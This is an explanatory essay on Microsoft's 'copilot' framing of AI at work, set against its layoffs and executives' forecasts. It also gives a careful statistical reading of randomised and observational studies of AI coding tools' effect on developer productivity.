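# Microsoft's "copilot" view of AI at work and the studies behind it

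## What does Microsoft mean by calling AI a copilot?

Copilot is the brand name of Microsoft's AI assistants and the company's shorthand for its view that AI at work should draft and suggest while a person stays in charge. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft bought in 2018, first used the name for a tool that suggested code to programmers. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, extended it to the company's office software, and the name came to stand for the view that AI assists workers and does not replace them. Microsoft has since moved from assistants that answer requests to agents that carry out long pieces of work. It has also cut thousands of jobs, and its leaders now talk about work differently than they did in 2023.

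### Tasks and jobs

Augmentation means that AI helps a person do a task that the person still carries out and controls. Automation means that AI carries out a task that a person used to do, with or without a person checking the result. A lawyer who writes a contract and takes a few suggested clauses from a model is using AI for augmentation. If the model writes the contract and the lawyer only reviews it, the drafting has been automated. Cases between these two can be hard to classify, because it is unclear how much of a draft someone must rewrite before it counts as her own work.

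Both terms describe tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and neither term determines how many jobs there will be. Suppose ten analysts each finish ten reports a month, and their employer needs a hundred. If a tool helps with every report and raises each analyst's output to 12.5, eight analysts can do the work of ten, even though no analyst has lost a task to a machine and each still controls her reports. The employer still needs all ten only if it wants at least a quarter more reports. It may, since people use reports for more purposes when they are cheaper. If it now wants 150 a month, it needs twelve analysts.

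Conversely, fully automating a task can leave the job in place. An accountant whose software enters the invoices still has clients to advise. The theme of Platformer's column *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* is that tasks are getting easier to automate and jobs are not. The columnist found a good case for that view in an interview with Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who thinks AI companies underestimate how hard it is to automate a whole job. So "copilot" could accurately describe AI's role in every task and still be a poor guide to employment. Microsoft's executives move freely between talking about tasks and talking about jobs, so it helps to keep the two apart when reading them.

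### From completing code to carrying out the work

In 2022 and 2023, programmers used GitHub Copilot mainly to complete code as they typed. The model took in the code around the cursor and suggested how the line or function might continue. The developer accepted the suggestion with a keystroke or ignored it and kept typing. This is a very clear case of augmentation, because the developer saw everything the model produced before it entered the file, usually in pieces short enough to read.

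A coding agent works differently. The developer gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent plans the steps, writes code, runs it, and revises it when something fails, over many rounds. Even if the developer chose the goal carefully and comes back to check every line, the agent wrote the code, so by the definitions above it has taken over that task.

Nadella gave a similar history of the product in a November 2026 interview with Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer who hosts a podcast on software engineering (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). Copilot began as code completion, Nadella said. The rival editor Cursor then built a strong agent mode, which Microsoft matched, and in 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code moved the work out of the editor and onto the command line, where a developer types instructions. Within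 about six months, he said, the editor "kind of faded away". The copilot metaphor had made sense in the editor, where a person typed with Copilot alongside, and that setting was disappearing.

### The case for a copilot in 2023

Microsoft drew the contrast between copilot and autopilot in the 2023 essay that introduced its AI assistant for office work. "AI on autopilot" meant the AI that people already had and barely noticed, which personalised their news feeds and suggested the ends of their emails. "AI as copilot" meant AI that people address on purpose, in ordinary language. At this stage the contrast was more about who starts and steers the exchange than about jobs. Nadella said in the essay that the product was "giving people more agency". The essay then turned to work itself and treated "augmentation" versus "substitution" as a critical concept. It said AI could make a person who is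 good at something great at it, and could let people do things they could not do before.

One remark in the essay, which was part of the launch material, fits the copilot metaphor badly. Sumit Chauhan, a corporate vice president in the Office group, said that people traditionally did most of the work and computers came in for the final step, and that this "has been flipped". She welcomed the change because AI would take over the tedious part and free her for more creative work. But it would also mean that the machine does most of the work and the person finishes it, which is close to automation with a human check.

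Nadella explained the design more fully that December in an NPR radio interview with Inskeep, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*. He said the "one big design decision" was to build a copilot and not an autopilot, so that the human is in control and treats any output, whether code, text or image, as a first draft. Inskeep had asked Microsoft's Bing for little-known facts about Nadella, and the answer included a book of poems that Nadella never wrote. Nadella did not dispute the problem. He said that designers have to build the system around people and teach them to correct mistakes, and that the technology itself needs to get better.

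There are two arguments here for keeping a person in charge. The first is that AI makes mistakes, and this argument weakens as the tools improve, which Nadella said he wanted them to do. According to Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, by December 2026 he was writing that current models are already capable enough for much everyday office work. He advised companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" and to choose a model accordingly. The second argument is that people should direct their own work whatever the error rate. Better tools do not weaken this argument, and Microsoft has relied on it more and more.

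From the start, Nadella was careful when talking about jobs. Inskeep asked whether the technology would enrich those who control it while putting others out of work. Nadella answered that jobs would change and new ones would appear, and gave the example of a front-line worker in health care or retail who builds an application by describing it in English. He predicted better work for some people but did not promise that nobody would lose a job. In May 2025, Albergotti (2025), of the news site Semafor, reported that AI had not led Nadella to automate away Microsoft's workforce and had made him want leaders who can bring clarity in uncertain situations.

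Satya Nadella's best-known statement of this view came in a post at the end of 2025. Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI* quotes him as saying that people should always think of AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute". He was updating Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that he called for a new "theory of mind" to account for how people deal with one another once everyone has such "cognitive amplifiers", and that he saw this as a question of product design. Nadella was recommending a way to think about and design AI, not reporting what employers have done with it, and he wrote that what counts is how people choose to apply it.

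### Agents and a team of eleven

Microsoft's language had begun to shift before that post. In a July 2025 memo to staff, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) wrote that building tools for specific roles was no longer enough, and asked employees to imagine all eight billion people on Earth being able to "summon a researcher, an analyst, or a coding agent". The first two are job titles that Microsoft now also uses as product names. Researcher and Analyst are ready-made agents that come with a Copilot subscription, according to *Building the system for AI at work* (Spataro, 2026), a letter to customers from a Microsoft marketing chief. By June 2026 Nadella was pushing for organisations to treat AI agents like employees, according to *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026). The 2023 essay had presented Copilot as a tool that a worker uses, even though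 a copilot is also a colleague.

The clearest example of what Nadella now has in mind is the team of eleven developers who make Cowork, the AI agent in Microsoft's office applications. Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, reports that the developers direct AI agents that do most of the work, and that Nadella held the team up as a model at a New York Times conference in November 2026. "They build a software factory that builds the product," he said. "They don't build the product." In his memo sixteen months earlier, Nadella had used "software factory" to describe Microsoft itself, as Bill Gates first conceived it.

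People are in charge at Cowork, though agents have automated most of the programming. It is harder to tell whether the team shows a loss of jobs, because nobody has published how many developers the same product would have needed without agents, or whether Microsoft would have built it at all, and many software products were started by small teams before AI. Nadella was hopeful. He said people had swung from doubting that AI could write software to wondering why anyone needed software engineers, and were now rediscovering that the profession is "very much alive", with teams organised differently and engineers doing different work.

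Nadella would not guarantee this. Constantin notes that when Orosz asked whether Microsoft's offer of voluntary exits was a prelude to layoffs, Nadella did not answer. He said he wished he could tell staff that the future would "all be the same", but he could not. In Arshad's account, Nadella also said he wanted Microsoft's 200,000 people to flourish and their number to grow, but that they "will have to be configured in different ways".

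### Microsoft's own workforce

Microsoft laid off about 15,000 people in 2025, according to *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026). The company did not cite AI as a reason for the cuts, as *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) notes, and Nadella did not name it as the cause in his memo on the layoffs. He wrote at length about how strange it was to cut jobs while the company thrived, and said that overall headcount was "relatively unchanged" and capital spending was higher than ever.

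The company was more explicit the next time, in July 2026, when it eliminated about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial and Xbox organisations. In one paragraph of *The latest in our company transformation*, the chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told staff that the roles "are not being replaced by AI", and then that AI could now automate some of the tasks employees do every day. Both statements can be true, because a company can automate tasks without tying any particular dismissal to the automation. But they are an employer's account of its own layoffs, which outsiders have little means of checking.

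In October 2026, Microsoft invited about 60,000 employees in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to leave with support. They made up 27% of its workforce of 223,000, according to figures in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026). A spokesperson told John that the company expected under 5% to accept, which means fewer than 3,000 people, or at most a little over 1% of all staff. About 30% had accepted a retirement offer earlier in the year, but that offer had richer terms and went to roughly 8,700 long-serving American employees. Nadella used the language of 2023, presenting the exit offer as a way to give employees agency. He said those who felt stuck in their team could "vote with your feet", and that many of the places they might go were inside Microsoft.

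Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University whom John interviewed, saw no plan for major downsizing. Microsoft grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to 228,000 in 2024, and has kept most of that growth because it continued hiring during layoffs. Other economists see the offer as part of a shift among the big technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, according to Arshad. If these economists are right, AI affects jobs because spending on data centres leaves less money for salaries, which could happen even if no agent took over a dismissed employee's tasks.

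So the record does not show that AI caused the layoffs. AI may still have affected jobs even though headcount held steady, because the total can stay the same while who works there and what they do change a lot.

### Suleyman's eighteen months

While Nadella spoke of scaffolding, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft division responsible for Copilot, made a forecast that sounded like the opposite. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. At the time, Angelo contrasted the forecast with a 2025 survey of professional services, in which lawyers and accountants were trying AI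 on narrow jobs such as document review, with marginal productivity gains.

In June 2026 Suleyman restated the forecast on a podcast from the technology site The Verge. He explained that he had said tasks, not jobs, and that tasks are components of jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* describes a milder view, in which smaller office duties "increasingly become digitized, automated" and AI is a kind of helper. Both Neowin and Okemwa treated the restatement as a reversal.

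Suleyman is right that the February quotation says tasks, which many headlines changed to jobs. But "most, if not all" professional tasks is a far larger claim than smaller office duties. A lawyer who lost most of her tasks within eighteen months would have a different job, or none, even though nobody forecast the end of the job itself. The restatement therefore corrected a misreading and also retreated from the original claim.

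### A convenient word

An obvious suspicion is that Microsoft calls AI a "copilot" because the word suits its business. Microsoft sells its assistant for a flat monthly fee per employee. A customer that halves its staff needs half as many subscriptions, so Microsoft has good reason to describe AI as something that sits beside every worker. Spataro's letter shows this pricing changing. Agents carry a second charge based on the work done rather than the number of people doing it, and he tells customers to think of that cost as capital that "belongs to the business the way headcount does". Microsoft can now earn money from work that involves hardly any people. The letter still ends with the conviction that AI should "expand human agency, not narrow it", which readers may take as either a principle Microsoft has kept despite the new business model or a slogan.

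The word has political uses as well. Nadella told staff in 2025 that when Microsoft succeeds, the world around it must succeed too, and that this is how the company earns its "social permission to operate". A firm that sells AI to employers while cutting its own jobs needs that permission more than most, and "copilot" is a much easier word to use with a legislator or a trade union than "automation". The word also gives users some responsibility for the output. Nadella told Inskeep that "humans have to do their job too", and if the output is only ever a first draft, the person who sends it out unchecked shares the blame for what is in it.

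Microsoft's commercial reasons for making this claim don't make it false. Its reply, pieced together from Nadella's remarks in 2026, is that people direct the agents, that directing them is skilled work, and that jobs are changing rather than disappearing one for one. That seems right as a description of Cowork, since somebody has to set up the agents and decide what they should produce. But it only describes what the remaining workers do, and the worry is about how many of them there will be. That depends on how far AI raises each person's output and how much more work employers then want.

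Three studies by Microsoft researchers and their co-authors provide data on parts of this view: the 2022 experiment with GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, the field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company by Cui and colleagues, and the comparison by Tomlinson and colleagues of what people use AI for with what occupations involve. The first two are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ systematically only in access to it. Chance can still put a few more fast workers in one group. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to stray from the true value by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. If researchers ran the same trial many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true value. If a trial found a 20% gain in output with a standard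 error of 5 percentage points, the interval would run from about 10% to 30%, and the tool very probably helped. With a standard error of 15 points, the interval would run from about −10% to 50%, and the researchers could not rule out that the tool did nothing or slowed people down.

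## Did GitHub Copilot make programmers 55% faster?

In May and June 2022, freelance programmers who had GitHub Copilot finished one small job in 55.8% less time, on average, than freelancers who did not. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found the figure repeated more often than any other productivity number in the sources they collected. It is a fair summary of that experiment but a poor guide to programming in general, because trials that timed other work found much smaller gains and, in one case, a slowdown.

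### A toy server

Peng and colleagues advertised for experienced JavaScript engineers on Upwork, a freelancing site. They sent 166 offers, and 95 people accepted. They randomly assigned 45 people to a group that received Copilot and a one-minute video about it, and 50 to a control group without it. Everyone could search the web as usual. Most participants came from India and Pakistan, and the average participant had six years of coding experience.

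Participants had to write a toy HTTP server. HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. The program only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file, or the code 404 if the file did not exist, whereas a real server also listens for requests over a network. Participants started with a skeleton of code and twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not change. Their time was measured from when GitHub created their copy of the project to their first submission that passed every test.

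Participants earned more if they finished faster. Those who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, those who took between 61 and 90 minutes earned $80, and those who took more than 150 minutes earned $20. So they had a good reason to submit the first version that passed instead of spending another ten minutes making it tidy or secure.

### What the 55.8% means

Those who finished with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average, and those who finished without it took 160.89, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time. At those speeds, a programmer with Copilot would complete 2.26 times as many such servers per hour, an increase of 126%. "55.8% more productive" therefore understates the result. Peng and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they discuss what "a 55.8% increase in productivity" would do for the economy.

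The 95% confidence interval for the cut in time runs from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to completing between 1.27 and about nine times as many tasks per hour. The trial is good evidence that Copilot saved time on this job, but its estimate of how much is imprecise. Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes, which pulled up that group's average. Peng and colleagues say the result remains robust without them, but the estimated saving must be smaller. If the average covers 35 people, removing those four lowers it to less than 143 minutes and reduces the cut in time to about 50% at most.

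The participants' own estimates were lower. After using Copilot for an hour, its users guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. The control group, who had only watched the one-minute video advertising Copilot, also guessed an average of 35% when asked what it would have done for them. This match makes it doubtful that the users were reporting what they had experienced.

### How far to trust it

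The comparison of times covers only people who finished. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the survey, or 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the control group, and the difference in completion rates could easily be chance. But leaving out the others weakens the randomisation, because people did not drop out at random. The true saving was larger than 55.8% if Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have quit, since they raised the Copilot group's average time, and smaller if slow Copilot users quit while slow people in the control group kept going. Five people in the Copilot group started without the tool because they had not completed the sign-up, which would have made Copilot look less useful than it was.

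Peng and colleagues also concluded that less experienced programmers gained more, and suggested that Copilot could help people move into software careers. The evidence that gains varied with experience is weak. Each extra year of experience was associated with about eight fewer minutes saved, but the standard error was more than four minutes, so the 95% interval includes zero. The p-value was 0.063, which means that a pattern at least this strong would appear about six times in a hundred even if experience made no difference, and researchers usually require fewer than five. Peng and colleagues also tested several other characteristics on the same group of about 70 people, which made it more likely that they would find a pattern by chance.

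The choice of task matters more than any of this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that AI models learned from. Peng and colleagues partly concede this, noting that they studied a standardised task and not collaboration on a large project, and that the benefit may differ between tasks and programming languages. They also note that they did not examine code quality, which Copilot could raise by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or lower if the programmer pays less attention.

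Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, and the trial ended just before Copilot went on general sale. Random assignment and automatic timing made it hard for what the authors hoped to find to affect the measurement, but their hopes could easily have influenced the choice of what to measure. The task was short and self-contained, with tests already written, which suits a code-completion tool very well.

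The freelancers used Copilot to augment their own work, as in Nadella's account of a copilot. But each person had one server to write, however fast they worked, so the experiment could not show whether an employer with faster programmers would order more software or hire fewer people.

### From accepted suggestions to $1.5 trillion

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) estimated that AI coding tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to global GDP by 2030. Thomas Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. The paper cited the 55.8% result as evidence that Copilot works, but based its calculation on records of 934,533 users, who accepted nearly 30% of Copilot's suggestions. It treated this as a 30% gain in productivity and said the figure might well be conservative, because other studies had found 46% and 55%.

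They expected 45 million developers in 2030. A 30% gain would be equivalent to 13.5 million more, which they gave as 15 million "effective developers". They valued each one at about $100,000 a year, a figure derived from a recruitment firm's estimate of what the world economy loses for every missing skilled worker in any sector. Fifteen million times $100,000 is $1.5 trillion.

The calculation fails at the first step because the acceptance rate doesn't measure how much time Copilot saves. Suppose Copilot makes ten suggestions in an hour and the programmer accepts three, for an acceptance rate of 30%. If each is a single line, and she spends most of the hour reading old code and looking for a bug, Copilot has saved her a minute or two. If each is a whole function, it may have saved her half the afternoon. The paper also assumes that the world economy would absorb all the extra capacity, "with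 developers remaining in high demand". That may turn out to be true, but because it is an assumption and not a result, the estimate cannot support the view that AI adds to programmers' work without replacing them.

### Google's engineers

Google ran something close to a repeat of the experiment with its own staff. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) replaced the toy server with a similar task that a Google engineer might actually meet. In the summer of 2024, 96 full-time engineers had to add a message-logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, then update the tests and make everything run. Half of them used three AI features in Google's editor, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new place and wrote code from a plain-English instruction.

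The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114, a 16% reduction. After adjusting for seniority, hours spent coding each day and previous use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated a 21% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although the simple difference between the two groups is (p = 0.038). Like the Copilot researchers, Paradis and colleagues were testing their employer's tools.

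The two intervals overlap between 21% and 40%, so this result does not contradict the earlier one outright. Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is smaller most likely because Google's engineers differ from Upwork freelancers. The task probably matters too, since engineers who have to find their way around unfamiliar code spend less of their time writing code. The Google trial found no significant difference by seniority, though there was a slight tendency for senior engineers to gain more.

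A 21% cut in time means 27% more tasks per hour, close to the 26% rise in weekly output that Cui and colleagues estimated from field experiments. Michels and colleagues write that this 26% "roughly halved" the original Copilot figure, but they are comparing a rise in output with a cut in time. Measured as output, the figure fell from 126% to 26%, a much steeper drop, though the weekly figure also covers time spent on work other than coding.

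### METR's slowdown

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied programmers in more realistic conditions. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each.

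The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, so they could compare the same people's work with and without it. The developers had defined each task before this random assignment, so AI could not appear to save time just because the work was split into smaller tasks. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

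In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Copilot's users in 2022 had underestimated how much it sped them up, while METR's developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, so programmers' impressions of their own speed were unreliable in both studies.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. None of this applies to someone writing a toy server from scratch. Becker and colleagues said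 their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, so Copilot could have sped up the freelancers in 2022 while Claude slowed down the maintainers in 2025. However, the study of maintainers had only sixteen participants, and they reported their own hours.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many open-source programmers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The table gives the results of all the timed trials in the same units.

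| Trial | Date of tools | Change in time per task | 95% interval | Tasks per hour with AI, for each one without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | −55.8% | −89% to −21% | 2.26 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 2024 | −21% | −40% to +3% | 1.27 |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

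The minus sign in −18% means that tasks took less time with AI, but Michels and colleagues read the figure as showing that the original developers were still slower.

METR does not trust its late-2025 figures. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that developers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which probably made the measured gain too small. Hours also became harder to count because developers can work on something else while an agent runs. METR concluded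 that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for jobs that used to take too long to be worth doing, such as building a dashboard that a project does not much need. METR warns that the developers in its 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

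The tools have also changed a great deal since these trials. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, from the end of November 2026, returned to a design similar to the one used in 2022, in which everyone does the same job. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast on this job. Because both groups had AI, the pilot did not measure how much faster either was than people working without it.

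## Do developers with AI tools produce more in their ordinary jobs?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers who took up GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more pieces of work each week than they would have without it. The estimate comes from randomised trials with 4,867 developers at three large companies in 2022 and 2023. *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same headline figures. Unlike the freelancers who wrote a toy server in 55.8% less time, these developers did their ordinary jobs for months while the researchers counted what they finished. Copilot probably raised their output, but the results are consistent with a wide range of increases. Later studies of coding agents found bigger increases in code and much smaller ones in finished software.

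### Three companies and one measure

Cui and colleagues measured output by counting each developer's pull requests per week, since software companies record these automatically. A pull request is a bundle of commits, or small saved changes to the code, that together might fix a bug or add a feature. The developer's colleagues review it before it joins the main code.

Microsoft started first, in September 2022, and emailed about half of 1,521 developers an invitation to use Copilot. Accenture followed in July 2023 with 316 developers in Southeast Asia. It offered Copilot to about 60% of them, ran a training session and asked managers to encourage its use. The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,030 developers in its trial during the autumn of 2023, with randomly chosen teams getting access up to six weeks before others.

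The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to use Copilot, and six researchers, two of whom worked for Microsoft, analysed the data. Nobody registered an analysis plan in advance, which matters because the strength of the result depends on the method.

### Offered the tool but not using it

Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. ChatGPT did not exist yet, few people had heard of Copilot, and many may have overlooked the email. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because developers in the control group had begun to ask for Copilot too. Accenture's training and encouragement got more than 60% to try the tool within about two months. Still, 30% to 40% of developers across the three companies never tried it. Cui and colleagues, who had only anecdotal evidence about why,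 suggest that personal preference and doubts about the tool's quality played a part.

One fair comparison is between all the developers randomly assigned access to the tool and all those who weren't, whether or not they used it. The average difference is the effect of being offered the tool, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. It is usually smaller than the effect of using the tool, because it includes people who never opened it. Comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of random assignment, because developers who sign up for a new tool may differ from those who ignore it.

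The effect on adopters is the estimated effect on developers who took up the tool because they were offered it. Suppose half of the developers with an offer start using Copilot, nobody else does, and the group with the offer completes 10% more pull requests. If the offer made no difference to the people who ignored it, the whole gain came from the users, so their output rose by 10% ÷ 0.5, or 20%. That assumption is easy to accept when the offer was an email that went unread, but a little harder at Accenture, where a manager's encouragement might have made people work differently even without Copilot.

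Cui and colleagues report in their appendix that being offered Copilot raised pull requests at Microsoft and Accenture by 4.66% (standard error 3.56 points) before the control groups gained access. The 95% interval runs from about −2% to 12%, so the effect is not statistically significant. For the same weeks, they estimate the effect on developers who adopted Copilot at 20.16% (standard error 14.37). Both the estimate and its error are more than four times as large, so this effect is not significant either. A manager who only sends one email offering the tool should expect an effect closer to 5%. Cui and colleagues argue that the effect on adopters is now the better guide because coding assistants have spread quickly since the experiments.

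### How three noisy results make 26%

To get a more precise answer, the researchers also used data from after the control groups gained access, when the groups still differed somewhat in how many people used Copilot. They gave more weight to periods when that difference was larger. They estimated the effect on adopters at each company, then combined the estimates.

| Company | Developers | Rise in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the average |
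|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.38% | 12.88 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.94% | 18.72 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.03% | 42.63 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.08% | 10.3 | 100% |

The combined figure of 26.08% is a precision-weighted average, which weights each company's result by one divided by the square of its standard error. Microsoft's weight is 1 ÷ 12.88², or 0.00603, Accenture's is 0.00285, and the manufacturer's is 0.00055. These add up to 0.00943, so Microsoft has 64% of the total weight. The combined figure's standard error is 1 ÷ √0.00943, or 10.3. The manufacturer had the most developers but has the smallest weight, because its groups differed in access for only a few weeks.

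The 95% interval for the combined result runs from about 6% to 46%, and Microsoft is the only one of the three companies with a significant result on its own. The combined estimate gives extra weight to periods with a larger difference in use. Without that weighting, it falls to 18.73% with a standard error of 15.1, which is not significant. The weighting is sensible and other economists have used similar methods, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from a sample of nearly 5,000 people.

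*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller, inconclusive trial with Microsoft's engineers. The researchers gave some of them Copilot for three weeks and asked everyone to keep a daily diary. The final comparison had 35 new users and 29 people without the tool. Merged pull requests did not change significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people and so little time. The users came to see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, but did not trust the tools' code any more than before.

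### New hires, quality and an abandoned trial

Cui and colleagues highlight larger gains for less experienced developers. At Microsoft, adopters with less than the median time at the company completed 39% more pull requests, and longer-serving adopters 13% more, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The gaps in commits (27% against 8%, p = 0.28) and in builds, or attempts to turn code into a working program (35% against 9%, p = 0.26), are in the same direction, but they come from the same people and add little independent support. Without the weighting, the difference in pull requests is highly significant, with newer staff completing 31% more and longer-serving staff 18% fewer. The difference in adoption is much clearer, with 81.6% of newer staff eventually taking up the tool, against 72.1% of the others.

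The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, and no other measure of quality changed significantly. At Accenture, developers ran 92% more builds, but the success rate fell by 17%. The developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and running the code to see whether it worked. Demirer told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the researchers had no access to the code.

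Accenture had begun an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the developers taking part. Cui and colleagues give no cause for the layoff. It affected developers with and without an offer of Copilot about equally, but it came too early to show whether the tool affects jobs. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimate for adopters was a 39% fall in pull requests, but the standard error was 37 points and months of data on who was using Copilot were missing. Adding this trial lowers the combined gain from 26.08% to 21.34%, which is still statistically significant.

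### Eight developers or ten?

Before the trial, a Microsoft developer averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% rise means about one more a month. An Accenture developer averaged 0.13, partly because changes to a client's live software go through several rounds of checks. A pull request can contain a one-line correction or weeks of work. Cui and colleagues argue that its typical size stays fairly stable within a company, but a new tool could change that. Commits rose by only 13.55%, with a standard error of 10 points. This might mean that each pull request contained less, but the estimates are too rough to tell. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone needed the change.

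If each developer produces 26% more, eight can do slightly more than ten did before (8 × 1.26 = 10.08), so the employer can cut two jobs unless it wants more software. If only six of the ten use the tool, the team's output rises by about 16%, and the original amount of work takes between eight and nine people.

The trials cannot show how much more software employers want. Output rose, so the developers evidently had more work to do, but most teams have a backlog that would last through a trial of a few months. Walsh says that companies could do the same work with half as many workers, or employees could move on to other projects, and sees the second future in this experiment. That fairly describes what the developers did, but the companies were testing a tool, not deciding how many people to employ.

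### Command-line agents at Microsoft

By early 2026, Microsoft's engineers could use two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers already had code completion, chat and an agent in their editors, so this gain was in addition to any from those tools.

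Nobody assigned the agents at random. The researchers used 15 months of earlier records to measure how the output of engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January 2026 had moved with that of colleagues who never used either tool. They then used the colleagues' output after January to predict what the adopters would have merged without agents. The 24% is the difference between that prediction and what the adopters actually merged. It did not fade significantly over the four months of the study.

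This method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups, such as holidays. But if engineers took up agents in January because they were starting a big coding project, the extra output from the project would look like an effect of the tool. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if adoption had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, so the adopters were not already pulling ahead. This check cannot rule out another cause that began in January.

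When Cui and colleagues ignored random assignment in their data and compared adopters with everyone else before and after adoption, they estimated a gain of 8% at Microsoft, where the trial estimate was 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the trial estimate was 18%. The trial estimates are noisy enough that chance could explain some of these differences, but a comparison without randomisation could evidently be too low or too high.

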